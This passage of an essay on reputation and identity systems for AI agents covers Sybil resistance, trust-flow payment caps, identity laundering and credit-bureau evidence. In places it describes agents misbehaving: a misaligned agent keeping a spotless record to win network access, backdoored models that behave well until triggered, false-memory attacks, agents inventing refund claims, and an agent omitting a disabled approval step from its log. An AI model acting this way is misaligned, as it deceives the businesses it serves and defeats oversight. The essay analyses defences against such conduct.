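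The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from a real market of AI agents. In the model, every fraud damages the agent's reputation, and no honest agent suffers from a false report. The model also leaves out faults that the operator doesn't know about. A misaligned agent that weighs its own options may want something other than income. If it wants access to a company's network, losing six months of fees might not deter it, and a spotless record would be the obvious way to get that access.

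### Why newcomers have to pay

The six months without income depend on customers' distrust of new names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why this distrust is hard to avoid. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. In every period, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

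If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everybody except those who misbehaved in the previous period, which makes cheating unprofitable. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, earn 2 instead of 1 and return as a newcomer with a clean history. Everyone could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single malicious player or mistyped key would end cooperation across the whole market, and in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

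The alternative is for veterans to cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers accept this because they will become veterans themselves, and players keep their established names because a new name would mean being treated as a newcomer again. If players stay for ten periods on average, veterans need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95.

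Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better than dues when the market is large and players occasionally make mistakes. An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to offset what a player gains by cheating and returning under a new name. Dues create this gap with the smallest total loss because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses.

The 5% loss rises with turnover, reaching 14% if players stay for only four periods. Operators can create and discard AI agents far more easily than people can enter and leave a trade, so the loss could be larger still. In real markets, newcomers' dues take milder forms than outright cheating. For instance, new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who swap playing cards online have to send theirs first.

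### Other ways in

A market can replace dues with an entry fee. If the market shares the fees out among existing members, the money isn't wasted, and players who stay for an average time get their fee back. But the same fee hurts some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. If players stay for ten periods on average, the fee has to be at least 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 from a whole lifetime in the market. A fee that high would keep out poor players, as well as anyone who only wants to try the market for a short while.

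A stake is fairer than a fee because honest agents eventually get it back, but operators without spare capital still can't enter. A stake also requires a central authority to rule on misconduct, which is why Friedman and Resnick prefer plain entry fees. False complaints make those rulings harder. If most flags fall on honest agents, as they did under the four-report rule, a provider that seized stakes automatically would take most of them from honest operators.

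Sponsors can lend newcomers some of their own standing. The payment system *AgentValve* relies on a few sponsors that it assumes to be honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee, say 50, and a sponsor vouches for it up to that amount, so a fraudster who steals the full amount only breaks even. New buyers can make a first purchase through a sponsor without paying for the introduction. This approach excludes sellers who cannot afford the fee or who arrive after the sponsor has used up its budget.

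Starting with small jobs requires neither money nor connections. The purchasing agent could begin by ordering boxes of pencils and move on to larger orders after a few months. In Friedman and Resnick's model, this approach is less efficient than dues because the value of the larger orders that newcomers miss is lost. It suits general traders better than specialists, such as an agent that audits bank software, which may never be offered a small job. It also doesn't stop patient fraudsters, since handling small orders honestly costs them very little.

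Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one name that they cannot replace. To protect privacy, they propose a method that works like signing through carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An identity provider checks that this person has not had a name before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the signature comes through onto the sheet. The applicant now holds a certified name that the provider has never seen. Digital signatures can do this electronically. Ford and Strauss suggest a less technical check, in which people attend events in person to collect one online persona each.

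This restores almost full cooperation without excluding anybody for lack of money, but it excludes people who cannot prove who they are, and those with one bad mistake on their record may never get a fresh start. For AI agents, the verified party would have to be the operator, and a company can set up subsidiaries much more easily than a person can find others willing to lend their identities. Someone must also decide how much activity each name covers. Friedman and Resnick ask whether a single name should cover one category of eBay auctions, all of eBay or every auction site. A wider scope makes misconduct harder to escape, which is the appeal of a cross-platform record, but it also links activities that people have good reasons to keep separate.

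### Paying for honest reports

None of these remedies helps if the reports are lies. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) examines three threats from strategic users. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), which draw on that chapter, list escape through a new name, incorrect feedback and Sybil attacks.

One remedy for incorrect feedback is peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their reports predict one another. In an example from Loiseau, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of customers and a poor one 45%. A satisfied customer should therefore put the chance that the next customer will be satisfied at 71%, and a disappointed one should put it at 54%. The score provider converts each report into the matching forecast and pays more if the forecast fits what another rater reports.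 If the other raters are honest, a rater earns the most on average by reporting honestly too.

Unfortunately, raters can also do well by all reporting "good" regardless of what happened. Under the logarithmic payment rule in the example, honest raters incur an average penalty of 0.63, while raters who always say "good" incur only 0.34, because their forecasts always come true. Loiseau thinks this outcome is less likely than honest reporting. That may be right for strangers, who would have to coordinate, but one operator with a hundred rating accounts could have them all report "good" without anyone else's agreement.

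### Can a system tell one rater from a hundred?

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot rule out fakes under realistic conditions. The system could set each identity a puzzle that takes up an ordinary computer's full capacity, but a party with the power of a hundred ordinary computers would pass as a hundred people. Unless the tests all happen at once, even a single ordinary computer can pass as several people by taking them one after another. The system could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for, but then a large enough group of fakes can vouch for any number of others.

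Traupman mentions that requiring registrants to do some computation or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups, could slow mass registration. CAPTCHAs would be pointless in a market for AI agents, where the legitimate participants are software too.

If fake identities will get in, the scoring rule has to withstand them. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* that symmetric rules, a large class, cannot. Traupman defines symmetric rules as those whose scores stay the same when the identities are relabelled. The Beta score is symmetric because it counts every rater's report equally. An agent with two good reports and eight bad ones can raise its score from 0.25 to 0.79 by adding thirty fake good reports. PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings, is also symmetric, although it gives more weight to links from highly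 ranked pages.

In the proof, an attacker copies the entire network, creating a fake identity for every real member and a fake report for every real report. A rule that ignores names gives the fake counterpart of the most trusted member exactly the same score as the real one, so the attacker now owns an identity that nobody outranks. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can protect its rankings even from attackers who add just one extra identity.

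### Trust that flows from somewhere

A reputation system can avoid this problem by treating some identities differently from the start. Usually it traces trust outward from the supplier who is deciding whether to deal with an agent. Copying the network then fails because no trust leads from that supplier into the copy.

Maximum flow, the best-known method of this kind, treats trust as water in pipes. If supplier A has had 10 units' worth of good dealings with B, a pipe of capacity 10 runs from A to B. An agent's score is the most water that can reach it from the reader, which can't exceed the combined capacity of any set of pipes that separates the two. A fraudster can create a thousand fake identities with enormous pipes between them, but water can reach them only through the few pipes that honest parties have built.

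Loiseau notes that under maximum flow, fakes cannot raise an agent's own score but can still improve its rank. For example, an agent can cut off trust that would have passed through it to a rival. PathRank prevents both by looking only at the shortest trust path from the reader to each agent, but this discards a lot of evidence. Fifty suppliers with the same complaint may count for no more than the one on the shortest path. This trade-off is awkward for a cross-platform system, because the statistical case for pooling depends on counting reports from strangers.

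Trust-flow methods also have limits. *On the sybil-proofness of accounting mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies systems that track how much work each member has done for others and received in return. It shows that under reasonable assumptions no such system is fully Sybil-proof, and that maximum flow gives only limited protection. A trusted member can vouch for its own fake identities, which can then receive work without doing any. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes minimum requirements for resisting the more profitable attacks of this kind.

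Several designs limit the damage from fake accounts that get through. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) limits an attacker's bogus votes to the number of trust links from real users to fake ones. Post, Shah and Mislove apply maximum flow to online marketplaces, using a network whose links are built from past successful trades. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* caps the harm each bad user can do at an amount that does not depend on the number of users. The cap covers both malicious and incompetent users, so the protocol does not have to distinguish between them.

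### How AgentValve caps losses

*AgentValve*, published in October 2026, applies this idea to payments between AI agents. A global score sets no limit on how much a buyer risks, since a score of 0.99 might seem to justify a payment of $10 or $10,000. *AgentValve* replaces the score with a network of trust links, each with a monetary capacity, and allows a payment only if the links between buyer and seller have enough free capacity.

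Suppose buyer E wants to pay 5 to seller C. E has no link to C, but E trusts B and B trusts C. Software on a blockchain checks that both links have at least 5 units free, transfers the payment and reserves 5 units on each link. What happens next depends on E's feedback:

- Positive feedback frees the reserved units and creates a direct link worth 5 from E to C.
- Neutral feedback, or silence until a deadline, only frees the units.
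- Negative feedback destroys the 5 units on both links.

A buyer's bad experience reduces the trust others have placed in the seller, without anybody computing a score. The system reserves capacity before the payment goes through, so two buyers can't rely on the same units at once.

Under *AgentValve*, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of their links to dishonest ones at any moment. If two honest agents each have a link of 10 to a fraudster, the cap is 20, and neither fake identities nor fake praise behind those links can raise it. The cap holds even if nobody knows who the fraudster is. The developers compared *AgentValve* with two policies that set payment limits from global totals of positive feedback. With 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold under those policies but stayed the same under *AgentValve*.

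Attackers can also pose as buyers and destroy honest sellers' capacity with false complaints. To do this on ordinary routes, they first need links into the honest part of the network, which they can get only by paying honest agents. Each unit they pay can destroy at most H − 1 units of capacity between honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links a payment may pass through. With a limit of 16 links, each unit paid can destroy up to 15 units. The attackers receive real services for their money, or perhaps a refund, so their net cost could be much lower than the amount they pay.

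This protection also blocks some payments. The developers built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments on it. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of them under any routing rules, and the loosest rules they tested let only 50 through. On a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all 100 payments succeeded under the same rules. The system thus works worst in a young market, where few agents have had time to build links.

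The cap also limits only how much a seller can steal at one time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system frees the capacity and the seller can do it again. Honest work also raises the cap, because every well-rated payment adds its full value to the link between buyer and seller. A patient fraudster could do 10,000 units' worth of real work for one buyer, build a link of that size and then steal up to the cap. *Tempting the Agent* describes the same temptation, but here the final theft has a known maximum, and the fraudster has to do a lot of honest work to raise it.

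The maximum covers only payments. If a supplier pays an agent $5 to tidy up a customer database, *AgentValve* counts only $5 as at risk, even if the agent copies and sells the database.

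## What a record can attach to: instance, configuration, model or operator

The statistical and economic arguments for reputation both depend on the next supplier dealing with the same agent that the record describes. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this cannot be safely assumed for agents built on language models, and conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to them. Their objection applies even if every report in the record is true.

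### Eight conditions for a reputation

Among people, reputation works as a loop. Someone cheats, others hear about it and take their business elsewhere, and the loss changes how the cheat and any onlookers behave. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this loop:

- Persistent identity: the rated party remains the same over time.
- Behavioural continuity: its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
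- Iteration: the same parties interact repeatedly.
- Memory: the rated party and the community both remember what happened.
- Observability: others can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it.
- Sanction sensitivity: losing reputation hurts.
- Costly identity: a new identity is expensive.
- Social learning: onlookers learn from what happens to others.

Human beings meet most of these conditions because each has a single body that lasts, feels pain and cannot be copied. A language-model agent's operator can replace any part of the agent without changing its name. The agent's behavior also depends heavily on the role its instructions assign. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

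A penalty also has no lasting effect on the model, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent, in its instructions, that it has been punished for past misconduct. The agent might write remorsefully, but it would retain nothing of the punishment once the operator cleared the instructions. Anyone who has the software can also start an identical copy within seconds.

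The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have wavered between holding each personality responsible, treating the personalities as symptoms, and holding the one body responsible for everything. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because, unlike the personalities, they don't share a body.

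### Three forms of identity laundering

In config-swap laundering, an agent keeps its name while its configuration changes. The operator of a purchasing agent could complete 2,000 honest orders with a careful, expensive model, then switch to a cheap one that invents refund claims. The configuration can also change without any bad intent, since cloud providers routinely update models without renaming them. Blockchain identities such as those of ERC-8004 don't prevent these changes because they are tied to a wallet address, not to the software that uses it.

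Clean-slate laundering means abandoning an identity with a bad record for a new one. Requiring dues and stakes from newcomers makes this expensive. Hu and colleagues accept that large enough deposits could make creating fake identities in bulk unprofitable, but object that the deposits would then be deterring abuse instead of the reputation system.

In fork laundering, an attacker copies a trusted agent, alters the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original. The attacker can sometimes reproduce a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and training a substitute on the answers. Fork laundering seems the easiest of the three to defend against, at least for suppliers who use a registry, because the copy lacks the original's cryptographic keys and would have to start with an empty record. It would mainly fool people who judge an agent by how it writes.

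Attackers can also take over a trusted agent without copying it. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. A compromised agent keeps its good score, so other agents that rely on the score will accept whatever it passes on.

### Prediction without punishment

Several of the eight conditions matter only for deterrence. A bad reliability rating helps a car's next buyer even though the car can't respond to it. Detection needs only observability, behavioural continuity and enough persistence to link the reports.

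Hu and colleagues partly concede this. They distinguish trust in someone's commitments, which they think is impossible with agents, from reliance on statistical regularities, which they describe as "degraded" by silent updates and drifting behaviour. The extent of that degradation can be measured. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and nine of them occurred at fairly similar rates in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so for those nine the old model's record would have been a fair guide to the new one.

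Some of the paper's theoretical evidence is also weaker than it looks. It cites a proof that if a model has any chance of producing some behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. But the proof doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs with the prompts the agent actually receives, which is what a supplier wants to know. The theorem that no symmetric scoring rule can resist Sybil attacks doesn't rule out rules that trace trust outward from the reader.

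Researchers have trained deceptive models that behave well until a particular trigger appears, and safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Such a model's clean record would be misleading. An agent could also build up a good score and then exploit it to commit one large fraud, as human sellers have done, but the agent might need only hours to build the score.

### Operators, companies and better models

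Even if an agent can't feel a sanction, its operator can. Hu and colleagues agree that sanctioning the operator works for today's hosted services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person blamed may have had little control over what happened. In extreme cases, such as abandoned agents that are still running or agents that pay for computing from their own wallets, there is nobody to blame.

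For now, most of the agents that businesses meet can probably be traced to a person or company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as of the end of 2025, all of them company products or projects with an identifiable developer. Its selection favoured popular products and important developers, so it may miss the agents that would worry a supplier most. Even among the agents it covers, responsibility can be unclear. With HubSpot's agent builder, for example, the business that sets up an agent cannot inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every use. A lower score would put pressure on both companies, but neither could fix every fault alone.

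If an agent has no operator, suppliers can refuse to deal with it. This would protect them if they can recognise such agents, but it would not deter anyone.

Companies have no bodies either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation depends on people, since shareholders can lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent can have a reputation in its own right. But it also implies that a name without a body can carry a reputation as long as people stand to lose by it, which is an argument for keeping records on operators.

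They also don't think better models will solve the problem. Training may make an agent's character steadier, but it won't stop an operator from replacing the model or copying the agent. That is true, but it is a reason to check configurations rather than abandon records. Their argument about models that keep learning after release is more troubling for reputation systems. Such a model might remember a penalty, but its behaviour would keep changing, so its record would go out of date faster.

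### Constraints set in advance

Hu and colleagues want to replace punishment after the fact with controls that operate before or during an action. Their system would cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its configuration, monitor its behaviour in real time, and automatically restrict or shut down the agent after a breach.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes one such control. An agent declares what it intends to do and receives an identifier for that action. Independent parties then check the preconditions and sign their findings together with the identifier and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse the evidence for another action. In the purchasing case, a refund might go through only if the delivery company had signed a statement that the box never arrived. That would stop the false claims even if nobody knew the agent's history.

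It would not stop the invented rival price unless the rival took part, and it would not stop any harm for which nobody had written a precondition. Checks also take time and money. A supplier that wants to reserve the strictest checks for the riskiest agents needs a way to identify those agents, and a record is one of the few available.

Monitoring doesn't remove the need for pooling either, because each of the fifty suppliers could watch the purchasing agent continuously and still see only three odd orders. The paper's version of configuration binding also includes a "reputation reset" whenever the configuration changes, so it still relies on reputation records. The paper's argument is much stronger against records attached to names than against records in general.

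### Four units of record

A report of a false refund claim could attach to the instance, its configuration, the underlying model or the operator. An instance is one running copy of an agent and may exist for only a few seconds.

| Unit | What its record predicts | Whom it deters | How to launder it | Data it pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Conduct in the rest of the task, for example after a hijacking | Hardly anyone | Shut it down and start another | Often one task |
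| Configuration | Conduct on similar work until a part changes | The operator who chose it | Swap a part secretly, or make a trivial change to shed a bad record | Every copy with the same setup |
| Model | Faults shared by agents built on it | The model's developer | Release it under a new name | Agents of many operators |
| Operator | Honesty and care in testing and supervision | The operator | Form or buy another company | All the operator's agents |

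Suppose each instance does 250 jobs, twenty instances share a configuration, an operator runs four such configurations, and a thousand such operators use the same model. A record would then cover 250 jobs for an instance, 5,000 for a configuration, 20,000 for an operator and 20 million for the model. If one job in 2,000 involves a violation, the instance's record has a 12% chance of containing at least one, and the configuration's record has a 92% chance. The operator's and model's records are almost certain to contain one.

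A model's record can be the largest and still be the least informative. If one purchasing agent makes 150 false claims, they amount to fewer than one per 100,000 jobs in the model's record, so nobody would notice them.

A few model-level records would cover most of the market. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. A fault in one of these families could affect many products, and a shared record would be the quickest way to find it.

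But the same record would count careless operators' faults against careful ones and give operators little reason to improve. If one of a thousand equal operators eliminated its violations, the model's violation rate would fall by a thousandth. The developer has a much stronger incentive and can correct the model for everyone. Also, nine of the thirty agents let users choose among models from different providers, so the product's name doesn't reveal which model did the work.

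A registry can record the instance, configuration, model and operator in each report, and comparing reports can then help locate the fault. Suppose one firm's purchasing agents make false claims in 7% of orders, while other firms' agents on the same model do so in 0.2%. The likely cause is then the firm or its configuration. If the firm's agents on a different model also reach 7%, its instructions are worth examining. If every firm on the first model has a rate near 7%, the model is the more likely cause. These comparisons are rough evidence because firms give their agents different work, but they could help distinguish a dishonest operator from a misaligned model.

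Detailed labels reduce privacy when the operator is a private person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone whose agent is looking for a flight to a job interview. The flight has to accommodate a medical condition, and the person doesn't want their employer to find out about the interview. Each service might need only part of this information, but an identifier that links the agent's activities across sites could let someone assemble all of it.

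### What the identity tools prove

Many organisations can't yet tell which of their own agents took an action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five agents use the same key, a complaint about that key could concern any of them.

**Signed requests** show a website who sent a piece of automated traffic. As *Web Bot Auth* explains, whoever runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs its requests with the other, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, proposed an architecture for this in June. A September draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), specifies how websites find the published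 keys. (The IETF develops the internet's technical standards.)

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the private key. It doesn't reveal the model, the instructions, or whether the user approved the request. If a service signs for all its customers with one key, the signature doesn't show which customer sent the request either. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the thirty products in the index that signed its requests. Seven published stable identifying details, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

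**Agent Name Service** connects an agent's identity to a web domain. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks who controls the domain and issues a certificate for each version of the agent. The authority enters every registration in a public log that nobody can alter. Any change to the software requires a new version number and certificate.

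The log proves which version the operator declared and when, but not that this version is running. An operator could therefore swap the model secretly and not register the change. The system's monitoring service compares the agent's public domain records and description with the log, and a secret swap might change neither. The registration authority leaves judging conduct to separate scoring services. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts under active development.

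"Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' "Know Your Customer" rules, establish whether an agent is authorized to act. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises services to check the operator's signature and whether the user's permission covers the exact action. The service then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation, and issues a receipt. An agent that passes all these checks can still lie, for example by making a false claim in a refund request it has permission to submit.

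Loosemore also warns that many agents will work through the user's own browser or phone, where a service may not be able to tell them apart from the user. A registry could then record a complaint only against the user's account. The service's own limits would still work, because they apply to an action regardless of who performs it.

**Configuration binding** addresses the secret swap. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes software that compares an agent's model, tool code and instructions with an approved version before each run. It checks the instructions by comparing hashes, short codes that change if the text changes. In tests, this check stopped every model swap, tampered tool and replaced instruction. Without it, 0% of model swaps, 81% of tampered tools and 27% of replaced instructions were stopped, the last only by the model's own refusal.

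These results show that the check detects changes in those three parts. It doesn't cover memory, and an approved configuration may behave badly without any tampering. The supplier also has to trust whoever performs the check. One solution is hardware attestation, in which a secure chip measures the software and signs the result. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) suggests including the agent's tools in the measurement, which would prove that nobody had altered them and that the agent had no others. It points out that harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. For instance, a tool that reads files and one that sends messages could together leak a company's data.

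*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) goes further by tying a particular result to the measured software, although its test used a stand-in for a real model. Even then, an investigator usually can't confirm the result by rerunning the model, because the same input can produce different outputs.

### How small a change should reset a record

Hu and colleagues would reset an agent's reputation after any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory. They acknowledge a "granularity problem" but leave it open. Taken literally, the rule would not work for an agent that adds to its memory after every job, because its record would never cover more than one job. Even if only software changes counted, weekly updates would leave each version with too few jobs to reveal rare violations.

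Resets also erase bad reports, so an operator could escape a poor record by making a trivial edit to the instructions. Agent Name Service avoids this by letting records outlast versions. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* says that even a minor version change creates a new name in its registry. But a scoring service can file reports under the domain, which stays the same, or under a legal identifier that covers all of an organisation's domains. Courtney and colleagues also require the registration authority to cancel the old registration if control of the domain changes, which makes it harder to buy a domain for its reputation.

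Another approach is to agree in advance which changes matter. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that each agent's description list the parts that may and may not change, with a permanent log of important changes. In its example, a hypothetical setup of the coding agent Claude Code, the parts that may change include the choice of model. A record that stayed with the agent through every permitted change could therefore stay with it even after its model was replaced. The proposal warns against letting a system write its own description, because an agent that can switch off an approval step could omit that change from the log.

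Testing could show whether a change to an agent matters. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's answers to the same 32 questions before and after it moves to a new system. So far, the benchmark has compared only separately installed agents, not one agent before and after a move. It also tests whether an agent keeps its identity, not whether it stays honest. A test of honesty would need far more questions, because 32 honest answers would rule out only rates of dishonesty above about 9%.

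A registry could also carry part of the old record forward. Take an agent with 990 good reports and 10 bad ones, which has a Beta score of 0.989. If the registry halves the weight of these reports after a small change to the agent, the score falls only to 0.988, and the standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. If it cuts their weight to 2% after a change of model, the score falls to 0.945, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points. That seems reasonable for a largely unknown agent from a known source.

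This still lets operators dilute bad reports by making changes. The registry could keep bad reports at full weight and discount only the good ones, but then the same change of model would reduce the score to 0.65, giving operators a reason to keep a faulty model in service. It is probably better to discount the configuration's record and leave the operator's intact, so the operator remains answerable for what its earlier agents did.

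### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity that could carry a lasting record. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the AI systems that act together toward the same goals. Thick identity matters if the law is to influence agents directly. In the paper's example, Anna gets the blame whenever her identical twin Betty misbehaves, so Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. Punishing one copy of an agent could likewise fail to deter another copy that did the harm.

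Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities. The agent in charge would hold a digital key to the company's assets and could issue limited permissions to other agents. For example, one copy might only be able to read network settings, while another could spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the company's own act, so a supplier wouldn't need to know which copy it had dealt with.

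Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition for resources. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power to pursue them. The agent with the key therefore has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A company that shares control too freely will waste its assets and fail, so the companies that survive should be those that act coherently.

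An A-corp would give a score provider a lasting name, assets that a court can seize and an owner to trace. Hu and colleagues call the proposal a constructive complement to their argument, but note that it restructures liability and doesn't make the agent accountable. It also does little to help predict behavior, because an A-corp keeps its name even if every model inside it changes. Competition eliminates companies that run out of money, but a successful fraudster may stay solvent for a long time.

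The deterrent is also limited to the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their investment, although courts can hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital. An A-corp with $1,000 in assets and access to a customer's $1 million has little to lose by stealing it. A minimum capital requirement would help, much as a stake would.

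Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they always acted through human officeholders who could be legally questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp has human owners, but AI agents would hold the decision-making positions that those officeholders held.

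Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" on May 29. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the bill's rule that such a company must pay for the harm its agents cause. But the bill has no provisions for a registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may not be able to find out which company to sue.

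## Evidence from credit bureaus

Lenders in several countries have shared records on their borrowers for most of a century, so there is far more evidence about pooled reports in credit than in any market for AI agents. Some studies also separate detection (what lenders gain by seeing a record) from deterrence (how borrowers behave once they know lenders can see it).

### How a bureau works

Lenders send credit bureaus data on their customers' loans and repayments. The bureaus add information from sources such as courts and public registers, compile a file on each borrower, and sell reports to lenders considering an application. Jappelli and Pagano (1999), in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, explain that bureaus rely on reciprocity, which means lenders can see other lenders' data only if they supply their own accurately and on time. Lenders that don't may be fined or lose access.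 Bureaus have made exceptions for big customers. American Express at one time refused to share its data, but it bought so many reports that the bureaus kept selling to it.

Some bureaus collect only negative information, meaning defaults and late payments. Others also collect positive information, such as current debts and repayment history.

Jappelli and Pagano reproduce a sample file on an Australian borrower. It identifies him by name, date of birth, licence number, employer, and current and previous addresses. It lists three reported defaults, a court judgment over a debt, and the names of lenders who had asked about him. It also lists him as a director of a company in liquidation, and the bureau's files on companies refer back to the files on their directors. A registry of AI agents could link companies to their operators in the same way. An operator who closed a company with a bad record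 and opened another would then keep that record, unless the new company was registered in someone else's name.

### Why competitors share data

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) explains why lenders may share data about their customers even though this helps rivals poach the best ones. In the model, each bank knows how creditworthy local residents are but nothing about people who have just moved in. It has to charge all newcomers for the risk that some will default, and the safest ones may decide not to borrow. If banks exchange data, each can look up a newcomer's history with their previous bank. Banks gain more from this when people move often, the market is large and information technology is cheap. They gain less if they fear that new competitors will use the data against them.

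Brown and Zehnder's *The emergence of information sharing in credit markets* describes a laboratory market where lenders could choose whether to share information about borrowers. Lenders shared much more often when they had trouble telling good borrowers from bad ones, and less often when competition was stronger. Musto's *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004) mentions a large US card issuer that stopped reporting its customers' credit limits in 1997 because it feared that competitors would steal accounts.

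Guatemala's three main microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people with little or no collateral, set up a bureau called Crediref in 2001 because defaults were rising. According to *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2009), two rules eased the lenders' fears of one another. Only lenders that contribute data can consult the bureau, and its reports don't reveal who made each loan.

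Businesses that deal with AI agents are often like a bank lending to a newcomer, since an agent can approach thousands of suppliers that have no record of it. Most of these businesses should therefore want to share data. A large marketplace with years of its own data on agents has less to gain from sharing and could lose a competitive advantage. If such marketplaces refuse, governments may have to require them to share, as they have with lenders. Jappelli and Pagano found that public credit registers, to which lenders must report by law, are more likely to exist where private bureaus have not developed.

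De Janvry and colleagues note that lenders are generally willing to share negative information but hesitate to share positive information, because it reveals who their good customers are. If suppliers did the same, an agent registry would receive complaints but not the number of jobs that went well, which it needs to interpret them.

However, sharing positive information can weaken borrowers' incentive to repay. Jappelli and Pagano describe a model in which borrowers work harder to avoid default if lenders share only their past defaults. If lenders also learn that a borrower is fundamentally sound, one default does little damage and the borrower has less reason to avoid it. The Beta rule has the same weakness. A registry could keep the clean jobs for statistical purposes and show every proven fraud separately, so that the good reports don't hide it.

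### Repayment with and without a registry

In *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, Brown and Zehnder (2006) set up a laboratory credit market in which nobody could force borrowers to repay. They varied whether the market had a credit registry and whether the same borrower and lender could deal with each other again.

When borrowers and lenders could not meet repeatedly and there was no credit registry, the market collapsed, because lenders rightly expected borrowers to default. A registry significantly raised both repayment and lending. When repeat dealings were possible, the registry made little difference to the market's overall performance, because borrowers already repaid to keep their lender. But it weakened lenders' hold over their regular borrowers, who could now show a good record to other lenders.

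This suggests that a registry would deter misconduct most among agents that make one-off purchases. A supplier that gets a weekly order from the same agent can already threaten to end the relationship. But that threat works only if the supplier notices the misconduct. A lender always notices an unpaid loan, whereas the purchasing agent that makes three false claims per supplier could maintain fifty long-term relationships without any supplier becoming suspicious. The laboratory result therefore probably understates how much a registry could help in long-term relationships.

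Doblas-Madrid and Minetti (2013), in *Sharing information in the credit market*, studied loan contracts from a US credit bureau that lenders joined at different times. Firms had no say in when their lenders joined, which makes it easier to separate the effect of sharing from changes in the firms themselves. Late payments and defaults fell after lenders joined, especially among firms that lenders otherwise knew little about. Jappelli and Pagano compared countries and found more bank lending and lower credit risk where lenders share information, though those countries differ in other ways.

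### Screening and deterrence in Guatemala

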